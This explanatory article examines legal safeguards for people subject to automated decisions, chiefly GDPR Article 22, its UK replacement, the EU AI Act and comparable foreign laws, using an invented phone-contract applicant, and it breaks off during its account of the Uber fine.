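# Human review, appeal and reassessment of AI decisions that affect people's rights

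## What are human review, appeal and reassessment, and which decisions call for them?

Human review, appeal and reassessment are safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software produces from data, with or without human involvement. Phone companies, banks, insurers and online platforms all rely on such decisions. With these safeguards, someone who objects to a decision can reach a human who can change it, and can get a second decision on the case.

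Ruth, an invented customer, applies on a phone company's website for a two-year contract with a handset. The company's software fetches her credit file, computes a score and refuses her within seconds. Nobody at the company reads her application or takes any other meaningful part in the refusal, so it is a solely automated decision. It is also a mistake, because Ruth has never missed a payment and the unpaid bill on her file was left by a previous tenant at her address.

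In a similar case in Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit scores. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) sets out the facts and the ruling.

### Where a person can step in

Human intervention means that a person takes part in an automated decision and has the power to change it. In Ruth's case, this could happen at four points.

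The earliest comes before any decision. The software can pass doubtful applications to staff instead of refusing them. CompareMyMobile's *Mobile networks' credit check process explained*, a guide from a price-comparison site, describes networks where software usually decides but some applications go to a credit-checking team. A member of that team might have noticed that the name on the debt was not Ruth's. But the software has to pick out the doubtful cases, and Ruth's file does not look doubtful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against counting on such handovers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if its designers built in no way to refer the case.

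A person can also step in after the software has produced its output but before it takes effect. The EDPS considers this the most consequential stage, because a reviewer can still prevent the harm rather than repair it later. With an online refusal, there is almost no time for this, as Ruth sees the result at once. There is more time when the company has scheduled a disconnection for the following week.

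An appeal is a request by the affected person that the firm look at the decision again. Ruth appeals by writing to the firm, explaining about the previous tenant and enclosing her lease. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses "human involvement" only for a person's part in making the decision and "human intervention" only for a review that the customer asks for afterwards. The text is a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), on which the ICO (2026) consulted from 31 March to 29 May 2026.

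If the company still refuses, Ruth can seek external review from an ombudsman, a dispute body, a regulator or a court. According to the ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, the usual order is to complain to the firm first and then to the regulator, with the courts as a separate option. It is not obvious how far a court's review may go. In November 2024 a court in Sofia, hearing a mobile operator's claim against a customer for unpaid sums, asked the CJEU whether a judge may review a decision that the operator's system had generated, and whether the judge may demand the source code. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) prints the questions in full.

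A person can have these four points of entry on paper and still be unable to use them. Contestability is how far the affected person can in practice challenge a decision and get it changed. It depends heavily on what the firm tells her. Ruth cannot dispute a stranger's debt if she does not know that the debt counted against her. In the Austrian case, the CJEU held that the explanation must let the customer understand which personal data went into the decision and how they were used. Handing over an algorithm does not meet that standard. The court suggested that it could help to say how far different data would have changed the result. For Ruth, that might be a single sentence saying that the company would have accepted her if not for the unpaid bill.

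### A fresh decision or a check for error

Reassessment is the second decision on the same case. A reviewer can make it in two ways, which lead to opposite results for Ruth.

A reviewer who checks for error asks whether the software applied the company's lending criteria correctly to the file it had. It did, so the refusal stands. A reviewer who decides afresh asks whether the company should give Ruth a contract, and accepts her after seeing from the lease that the debt is older than her tenancy. The ICO expects a firm's own reviewers to make something close to a fresh decision. They should look at the data the system used, consider any new evidence the customer supplies, and have the authority to change the outcome.

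An outside body may only review how a decision was made, without making a new one. In August 2025 Mr P, a Vodafone customer for more than ten years, applied for a phone contract in one of its shops. Vodafone refused him, refused him again on a credit appeal and then rejected his complaint. He went to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, including lenders who finance handsets. In the service's *DRN-6272733*, the ombudsman reviewed whether Vodafone had applied its own criteria and reached its decision fairly, and found that it had. She left the choice of criteria to Vodafone and did not make a new lending decision. This kind of review would identify a company that broke its own rules, but it would help Ruth only if the ombudsman decided that Vodafone should have caught the wrong entry on her file.

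### Systems that decide and systems that recommend

Suppose now that the software shows an employee a red "decline" label instead of refusing Ruth itself, and the employee clicks to confirm. Formally, the employee has made the decision and the software has only recommended it.

Whether that matters depends on what the employee does before clicking. Meaningful human involvement requires someone with the information, time, competence and authority to decide otherwise. An employee who has all four may override the system's recommendation. One who confirms several hundred labels a day probably will not, partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS cites a police force in Durham, England, which in 2017 began to use software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final custody decisions,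 but they frequently followed the rating. Some researchers call this arrangement "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the firm should treat the system as though it were deciding alone.

The distinction greatly affects how common automated decisions appear. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making, rising to 10% among large firms. It also notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support". In finance, 55% of the AI applications in use involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The low figures are weak evidence that software seldom decides the outcome, because they depend on firms' own descriptions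 of what their staff contribute.

Countries differ on which decisions their rules cover. The UK's safeguards apply only where no person was meaningfully involved. Australia's new disclosure rules, which start on 10 December 2026, also cover some decisions made by people. According to the law firm Holding Redlich's briefing *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), a company must mention a program in its privacy policy even if a person makes the decision, as long as the decision is significant and the program is a key factor in it. In Australia, Ruth could learn about the red label from the policy, but the disclosure duty alone would not get her case reviewed.

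### Why firms automate, and the mistakes that follow

Organisations automate decisions mostly for reasons of volume, speed, cost and consistency. A large operator receives more applications than its staff could read, customers in a shop want an answer while they wait, and each human assessment costs money. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that software applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas human decision-makers vary, and that a firm can audit and improve those criteria.

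The drawback is that a faulty criterion or a stale record also reaches everyone. Another problem is that prediction always carries a margin of error, as the ICO notes. A system that predicts who will fail to pay can wrongly flag a person or number, such as Ruth (a false positive), or wrongly let one through, such as a fraudster who gets the handset and never pays (a false negative).

In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 applicants will not pay. The software flags 400 of them and misses 100, which are the false negatives. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 applicants who would pay, producing 475 false positives. The company refuses all 875 people flagged, of whom 475, or 54%, would have paid. A system that is right about 95% of the applicants who would pay can still be wrong about most of the people it turns away, because those who would pay far outnumber those who would not.

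The company could loosen the threshold. If the software then flagged only 2% of the good payers, or 190 people, and only 300 of the bad ones, it would flag 285 fewer good payers, but 100 more contracts would go unpaid. No setting removes both kinds of error, and unpaid contracts affect the company far more directly than lost customers do.

Appeals can reveal only wrongful refusals, because a fraudster whom the software accepted will not complain, as Ruth might. The company usually doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have paid, so appeals are one of its few sources of information about false positives. The ICO asks firms to monitor the results because, if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the system itself may be at fault. The usual measure is the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that change on review. The EDPS's *Checklist on human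 intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, goes further and advises against putting into production any system that needs frequent human correction to work properly. A low reversal rate is harder to interpret, since it could equally result from accurate software or inattentive reviewers.

### Which decisions are significant

Safeguards such as human review and appeal apply only to significant decisions, meaning those with legal effects on a person or a similarly serious effect, such as loss of income, credit or an essential service. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists a person's finances, work, health, housing and access to essential services among the matters firms should weigh. It counts the automatic refusal of online credit as significant, and says that film recommendations on a streaming service usually are not.

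Ruth's refusal counts as significant because a contract with a handset is a form of credit. EU lawmakers have also named telecommunications as an essential service, alongside housing and electricity. Disconnection seems an even stronger case, because the customer loses a service she already has, and perhaps also the number her bank and employer use to reach her.

Even so, disconnection has been a disputed example of a legal effect. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities published draft guidelines that used the example of a customer whose phone is cut off automatically because he forgot to pay the bill before going on holiday. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a policy group, asked the authorities to reconsider the example (CIPL, 2017). In the final text, they replaced it with the cancellation of a contract.

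When software mechanically applies a rule that a person has already set, the ICO does not treat the result as a decision by the system. Its example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. On that reading, software that cuts off every phone line sixty days after a missed bill might escape the safeguards. Software that predicts which late payers will never pay, and cuts off only those, would still be covered, even though customers who are cut off lose their phone service in both cases.

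Much of what a phone company automates does not call for human review, appeal or reassessment. Software that routes traffic through the network, for example, makes no decision about a person. The presence of a human checker is little evidence of whether a decision affects someone's rights. *AI Ethical principles*, published by the mobile industry's trade body, the GSMA, includes the example of an app at the operator stc that describes a building or power meter from a photograph. A surveyor reviews the description and accepts, edits or rejects it, but no customer's rights depend on the result.

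Marketing is less clear-cut. An offer of extra data to customers who stream a lot of video is trivial for nearly everyone. But the ICO says dynamic pricing and discriminatory offers can be significant, and a price that someone can't afford has much the same effect as a refusal. A decision that barely affects most customers may also seriously affect a child or a person in financial trouble. If a firm can't reliably identify such people, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone.

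How much protection a decision needs also depends on how easily the firm can undo the harm. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which federal departments use to score their automation projects, sets impact levels partly by the duration and reversibility of the decision. An earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described the ends of the scale as "reversible and brief" and "irreversible and perpetual". A refused contract is fairly reversible, since Ruth can apply again or go elsewhere. A day without a phone is a brief loss for most people, but the firm may be unable to undo any harm to a customer who could not make an emergency call.

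The other consideration is how many people the decision affects. Ruth's refusal is no worse for her if others are refused too, but one bad rule can produce thousands of cases like hers, most of which will never be appealed. This is an argument for checking the system as well as individual complaints.

### What "fair and reasonable" can mean

The ombudsman in Mr P's case set out to decide what was "fair and reasonable" in the circumstances. People use that phrase to mean at least three things, and Ruth's refusal would be judged differently under each.

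It can mean that the outcome is right on the facts. By that standard the refusal fails, because the debt is not hers.

It can mean that the firm treats like cases alike. The software does rather well at this, since it would refuse anyone with the same file. A human reviewer may make treatment less consistent. If the company accepts Ruth because she appealed, another customer with the same stray debt who did not appeal still has no contract.

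Finally, it can mean that the firm listened to the person and explained its decision. A customer may have a good claim on this ground even if the refusal itself was justified. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5635877* (2025), the ombudsman upheld a complaint against the operator EE because it had not told a customer, Mr B, what factors had affected his attempt to get a phone on credit. EE had to pay him £100 for the upset this caused. Mr P also wanted to know why he had been refused, but the ombudsman in his case accepted that a lender may withhold its reasons because they are commercially sensitive, and he received no money or explanation.

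## What does the law require firms to offer?

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour on the basis of automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive turned this into a more general right. Breaches can now lead to large fines, such as the €825 million fine Uber received.

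The UK has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR, and the EU has considered rewriting the article in its own. Other countries have similar rules, but only some require a human to carry out the review.

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is both solely automated and significant. Ruth's refusal is both. If an employee had seriously considered her application before refusing it, the article would not apply, even if the refusal was wrong. But a company can't avoid the rule by having someone approve every score without reading it. Rijo notes that the EU's data protection authorities ruled out this kind of "token review" in their 2017 guidelines.

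Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" the decisions it covers (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Lawyers have long disagreed about what this means. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) describe the two readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If people have to invoke the right, a phone company could let software refuse everyone and arrange a human decision only for those who object. The other reading treats the article as a prohibition, so the company would need a permitted ground before using the software, even if nobody objects.

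The data protection authorities read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition. In 2023 the CJEU took the same view, describing the automated decision in the case before it as "prohibited in principle". This reading better protects customers who never complain, because the company's duty applies whether or not they object.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may use a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

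Ruth's phone company would probably rely on the contract exception, and would have to show that the automated decision is "necessary". The company could argue that it receives too many applications for staff to read and that customers expect an immediate answer. Ruth could reply that the company has staff who can assess credit, so the software is convenient but not necessary. Article 22 does not settle this question. The company could ask for Ruth's consent instead, but the GDPR requires that people be free to refuse, so her consent may not be valid if she can't get a phone without ticking the box.

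Even when an exception applies, the company has to offer safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, people must at least have the right to obtain human intervention from the company, express their point of view and contest the decision. Ruth can therefore get an employee to look at her case, and she can send in her lease. Because she has the right to contest the refusal, the company must treat her message as a challenge to it, not just as feedback. Other parts of the GDPR require the company to respond free of charge and normally within a month.

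Article 22 does not specify how the employee should carry out the reassessment, or whether it must be a fresh decision or a check for error. It also does not entitle Ruth to a contract.

The requirements are looser when a law authorises the automated decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that safeguards "may include" human intervention. This is accurate for decisions authorised by law, but it understates the rights of someone like Ruth, whose minimum safeguards include human intervention.

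Stricter conditions apply to special category data, meaning sensitive information such as a person's health or ethnicity. A company may use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

Articles 13 to 15 require a company to tell people that it makes solely automated decisions and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The CJEU interpreted this duty in its ruling on Dun & Bradstreet's credit assessments.

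### Why a score can be a decision

In many credit decisions, one firm calculates the score and another acts on it, so each can say the other is responsible. The CJEU addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the court had interpreted Article 22.

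Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes the case of a consumer whom a lender refused credit because of a SCHUFA score. The consumer asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score and wanted data erased. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

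The court said that it could. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It also took into account that, according to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led the lender to refuse the loan in almost every case.

The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the consumer could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The lender would have to explain the refusal but usually couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. By treating the score as the decision, the court placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information.

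The ruling covers a score only when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract, according to the operative part quoted by Michalsons, a South African law firm. The court did not say how strongly the company must rely on the score. A phone company that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly meets the condition, but one that weighs the score against income and ten years of payment history might not.

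If Ruth lived in the EU, the ruling could let her take her complaint to the credit agency as well as to the phone company, which is useful because the agency holds the wrong entry. The ruling could also cover the red "decline" label that an employee merely confirms. Even if the phone company claimed that a person took part in its decision, nobody took part in producing the score, and the company drew strongly on it.

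Credit agencies now also need one of the three exceptions, which is harder for them than for phone companies. An agency usually has no contract with the people it scores, and few of them will have given it explicit consent, so it will usually have to rely on authorisation by law. The CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a provision of German law was adequate authorisation.

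### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced the UK version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". She adds that it is not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a refusal made in January 2026.

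Article 22A keeps the EU's test for a significant decision. It also requires anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

Under the new rules, Ruth's phone company no longer has to show that refusing her automatically was necessary for a contract. It still needs a lawful basis for using her data, but it can rely on nearly any of the usual ones.

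Article 22B keeps a prohibition in two situations. One is when a decision relies even partly on special category data. The company must then either have explicit consent or show both that there is a substantial public interest and that the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

Software that disconnects late payers without using health data may run by itself. If the operator improves it to spare customers who depend on a medical alarm, the software is using health data, and the operator may have to involve a person in each decision. That is probably good for those customers, but it could give operators a reason to leave the information out.

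The other prohibition applies when a firm relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. The firm then need not weigh its interests against the customer's, but it may not leave a significant decision entirely to software. An operator that wants to block suspected fraudsters automatically would have to choose a different legal basis and weigh those interests.

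In the UK, Article 22C requires firms to tell people about significant decisions made about them solely by automated means, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These duties apply whatever the legal basis for the decision, so they apply more widely than the EU's safeguards, which are guaranteed only for decisions based on a contract or consent.

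Article 22C does not specify how thorough the human intervention has to be. The same section of the Act sets stricter requirements for the police. A force may withhold the safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect would harm an investigation, but it must then itself reconsider the decision as soon as it reasonably can, with "meaningful human involvement". Article 22C does not use that phrase for a review by a firm such as a phone company. The ICO asks in its draft guidance for reviewers who can change the outcome, but guidance is easier to alter than an Act.

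Ministers can also change which decisions the safeguards cover. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may make regulations specifying whether a certain kind of human involvement counts as meaningful, or whether a certain kind of decision has a significant effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and they can't amend Article 22C itself. But if regulations declared that a quick look at a credit score was meaningful involvement, the safeguards would no longer cover Ruth's case.

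### The case for each model

The main argument for the EU's model is that it protects people who take no action. The company has to justify its use of software in advance, and a regulator can challenge that justification without waiting for a complaint. Under the UK's model, a customer who doesn't know she can object, or doesn't have the time, gets little from the safeguards beyond a notice. In *The Digital Omnibus*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

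Supporters of the UK's model would say that the EU's prohibition makes firms argue over the word "necessary" and adds little to the quality of decisions, since a firm that passes the test offers the same human intervention as one in the UK. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*, from a law firm that advises large companies, presents the Act as giving businesses new opportunities to use AI. Some lawyers doubt that firms needed the change. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* says businesses lobbied for years to change the rules, often without realising that automated decisions were already legal.

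For an ordinary phone contract, a company in the EU can probably rely on the contract exception, so Ruth would have much the same rights in Dublin as in London. The two models differ more for firms that have no contract with the person, such as credit agencies. After SCHUFA, an agency in the EU needs an exception that applies, while one in the UK needs only a lawful basis and must provide the safeguards. UK courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit.

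The EU's model looks stronger as written, but the advantage depends on regulators checking whether firms' justifications are sound, because customers can't see them. The UK's rules have been in force for only ten months, which is too short to show whether customers are worse off under them.

Neither model helps much when a human takes a real part in a bad decision. Ruth would have no right to have the decision reviewed under Article 22 or its UK replacement if an employee had read her application carefully and missed the wrong entry. She would have to ask the credit agency to correct its records, or make an ordinary complaint.

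### What became of the EU's plan to change Article 22

The EU has considered moving in the UK's direction. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, includes the Commission's wording for Article 22.

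The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a rule that a company may make one on the listed grounds. The three grounds stayed the same, so this was partly a change of emphasis, but it would have weakened the idea that automation is the exception. A second change, to the word "necessary", would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. That would have settled the argument between Ruth and her phone company in the company's favour.

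The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, resisted the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the February text appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. A further draft in May (Council of the EU, 2026) reworded the article but kept the right. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* noted that the draft's explanatory text now also stated the right.

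The second change lasted longer. The explanatory text in the May draft still appears to let a company automate a contract decision that a person could have taken, provided it uses the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The presidency's June list of its main GDPR changes, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), did not mention Article 22.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two summaries of the position, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), cover personal data, cookies and the reporting of data breaches, and neither mentions automated decisions. This suggests that the Council has dropped the larger change, though it could have kept a small clarification about contracts that the summaries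 left out.

None of this is law yet. When White wrote, the European Parliament had not settled its own position, which it must do before the two institutions can begin negotiating a final text. Until they finish, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people rights after a decision, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly places duties on the firms that build and use the software. The Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by purpose, including assessing people's creditworthiness.

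Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output or stop the system. Article 26 applies to the firm that uses the system, such as Ruth's phone company. The firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

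Article 86 entitles a person to a clear explanation when a firm makes a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output and she believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must describe the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human was meaningfully involved, so it would apply if a conscientious employee had refused Ruth after consulting the score.

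But the three articles would entitle her only to an explanation, not to an appeal or a reassessment. Article 14 requires that someone be able to reverse the system's output, but not that anyone do so at her request. To have the refusal looked at again, she would have to rely on Article 22 or the company's own complaints procedure.

The Act's reach in telecoms is also fairly narrow. Annex III has a heading for essential services, but the uses listed under it cover only public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, not disconnecting a phone line. The Act also covers only AI systems, so a simple scorecard with fixed rules written by staff may fall outside it. Article 22 covers both AI systems and such scorecards, because it applies whatever kind of software made the decision.

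Firms do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*), and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

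The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when technical standards were completed, but the final version uses a fixed date. The delay directly affects the duties in Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk list, so Ruth probably can't make much use of it before December 2027 either.

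### Who can demand what elsewhere

Several countries outside Europe have rules similar to Article 22. The main ones are in China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) and South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA). In the United States, California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology, and Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024.

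| Place and rule | What the affected person can demand | Must a human do the review? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: PIPL, Article 24 | An explanation of a decision with a major effect on their rights and interests; the right to refuse a solely automated one | The article doesn't mention a review, but a firm can't answer a refusal with another solely automated decision | November 2021 |
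| South Korea: PIPA, Article 37-2 | An explanation; the right to refuse a fully automated decision with a significant effect, unless it rests on consent, a contract or a law | Not always: having a person redo the decision is one of several permitted responses | March 2024 |
| Brazil: LGPD, Article 20 | A review of a solely automated decision that affects their interests, including credit profiling; information about the criteria | No | September 2020 |
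| South Africa: POPIA, section 71 | Protection from significant decisions based solely on automated profiling; for contracts, usually a chance to make representations and enough information about the logic to do so | Not stated | July 2020, with a year for firms to comply |
| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | Notice, an explanation and a right to opt out, for decisions on matters such as lending, housing and work | Yes, if the firm offers an appeal in place of the opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
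| Colorado: AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Notice, reasons, correction of wrong data and an appeal against an adverse decision | Yes, if technically feasible | Postponed from February to 30 June 2026 |

The entries for the first four countries describe the rules as they took effect. Colorado's entry is the least certain because legislators postponed the Act to give themselves time to revise it, so the 2024 version may not be the current law.

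California's rules are not yet in force either. Rijo says firms must comply from 1 January 2027. A company can either let customers opt out of the automated decision beforehand or let them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn it. A phone company would probably prefer the appeal, because few people use one, whereas an opt-out could send many applications to its staff. The rules count instalment plans as lending, so a contract that includes a handset may well qualify, though a SIM-only contract may not.

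Whether a right to refuse is stronger than a right to a review depends on the exceptions. In South Korea, a phone company could argue that it needed the automated check to enter into the contract. If that argument succeeded, Ruth could not refuse the decision and would get only an explanation. In South Africa, she could include her lease in her representations, but section 71 does not explicitly require a person to read it.

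Brazil is the clearest case of a country deciding against human review. The LGPD, as first passed in 2018, gave people a right to review by a natural person. The government removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of the requirement in 2019, but the president vetoed it, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially start-ups', and would interfere with credit assessment. A Brazilian company can therefore answer an appeal by running the case through software again. If the software used the same credit file, it would refuse Ruth again.

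## When does a human's part in a decision count as real?

The rules on solely automated decisions still apply when human review is only a token step, but a firm can have an employee click "approve" and claim that she considered each case.

Suppose she confirms 400 refusals in a seven-hour day. She has about 63 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the file, so she will probably look at the score and little else. If nobody challenged the firm's claim, Ruth would lose her right to human intervention because of a person who barely looked at her case.

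Regulators and courts try to prevent this by asking whether the person's involvement was meaningful. Few cases have dealt with what that means, so most of the detail comes from regulators' guidance. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes a complaint that precedents from the CJEU and national courts are scarce.

### What regulators look for

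The EU's data protection authorities set out the basic test in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. The ICO summarised it in 2019, together with its own advice. Staff must check the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They must weigh it up and interpret it, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

The ICO also suggested looking at how reviewers behave over many cases, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Agreement alone does not show a problem, since a careful reviewer will usually agree with accurate software, but the firm needs some evidence that its reviewers took care. The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel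 confident that their employer would not penalise them for overriding the system. An employee who misses her targets whenever she disagrees with the software does not have real authority to override it.

The ICO develops these tests in its 2026 draft guidance. It expects the person to review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. The person should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

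A firm has to meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If a phone company's software refuses 1,000 people and staff examine 50 of the refusals, the other 950 are still solely automated. The ICO also does not count designing the system as human involvement, because the designers did their work long before Ruth applied. It does not count an employee only typing her details into the system either.

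Whether a person's involvement counts also depends on when it happens. The test in UK law is whether a person was meaningfully involved "in the taking of the decision", which the ICO takes to mean before the firm applies the decision to anyone. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and staff look at a case only if the customer objects. The ICO treats those decisions as solely automated, even though customers can appeal.

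Human involvement counts as meaningful when, for example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee's late arrivals but a manager reviews the records and decides whether to give a warning. The manager's task is fairly easy because anyone can understand a list of arrival times. A credit score that combines dozens of factors is much harder to question, so the ICO wants firms to examine any profiling critically.

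None of the ICO's five criteria sets a minimum review time, and choosing one would be hard because a simple case may take a minute and a disputed debt an hour. But even a well-trained reviewer with full authority needs enough time to consider the evidence. She can't take a credit file into account, for example, if her workload doesn't let her open it.

The ICO also tells firms to record how the person was involved. Without that record, neither the firm nor a regulator can easily tell an employee who considered a case and agreed with the software from one who just clicked to approve its output.

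The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This is slightly broader than the ICO's demand, which concentrates on the data behind the decision. The difference could affect someone whose credit file is misleading but has no visible error. A reviewer who looks only at the file would refuse her, but might not after asking about her circumstances.

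### Is the UK guidance final?

The ICO's guidance still seems to be a draft. After the consultation, the ICO listed the final version as due in "Winter 2026", but it does not appear to have come out by early December. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

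The draft is good evidence of how the regulator reads the law, but a firm could dispute that reading, and the wording may still change. A statutory code of practice would carry more weight, and regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write one on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and that it will probably not take effect until 2027.

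### What the ICO found among employers

Many firms may not know that they are making solely automated decisions. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to 30 employers about software that screens job applicants. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean for AI* reports that the ICO concluded many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The employers did not realise this or know which safeguards they had to offer.

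A recruiter might receive 1,000 applications, have software rank them and carefully read the top 50. She could truthfully say that she chose the new employee herself, yet overlook that the software alone rejected the other 950 people, whose applications nobody read. A phone company could make the same mistake if its credit team studied borderline applications while software refused everyone below a certain score.

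The ICO found that automation had benefited employers, especially in the early stages of hiring, but it wanted more consistent human involvement. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO also expects employers to test regularly for bias, with monthly reviews, and to tell applicants that they can challenge a decision and ask for a human to review it. A general privacy notice, or a reference to the software supplier's privacy policy, is unlikely to be enough.

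Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is nationally, and the ICO hedged its conclusion with the word "likely". Still, the finding is another reason to distrust the survey in which only 1% of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making.

### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerned a system in which, according to the regulator, no person approved the decisions, even as a formality. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Uber had cut them off from its app, and therefore from their income. The CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

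The Dutch authority examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them, and it suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of what could trigger a suspension: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings also led to temporary suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation.

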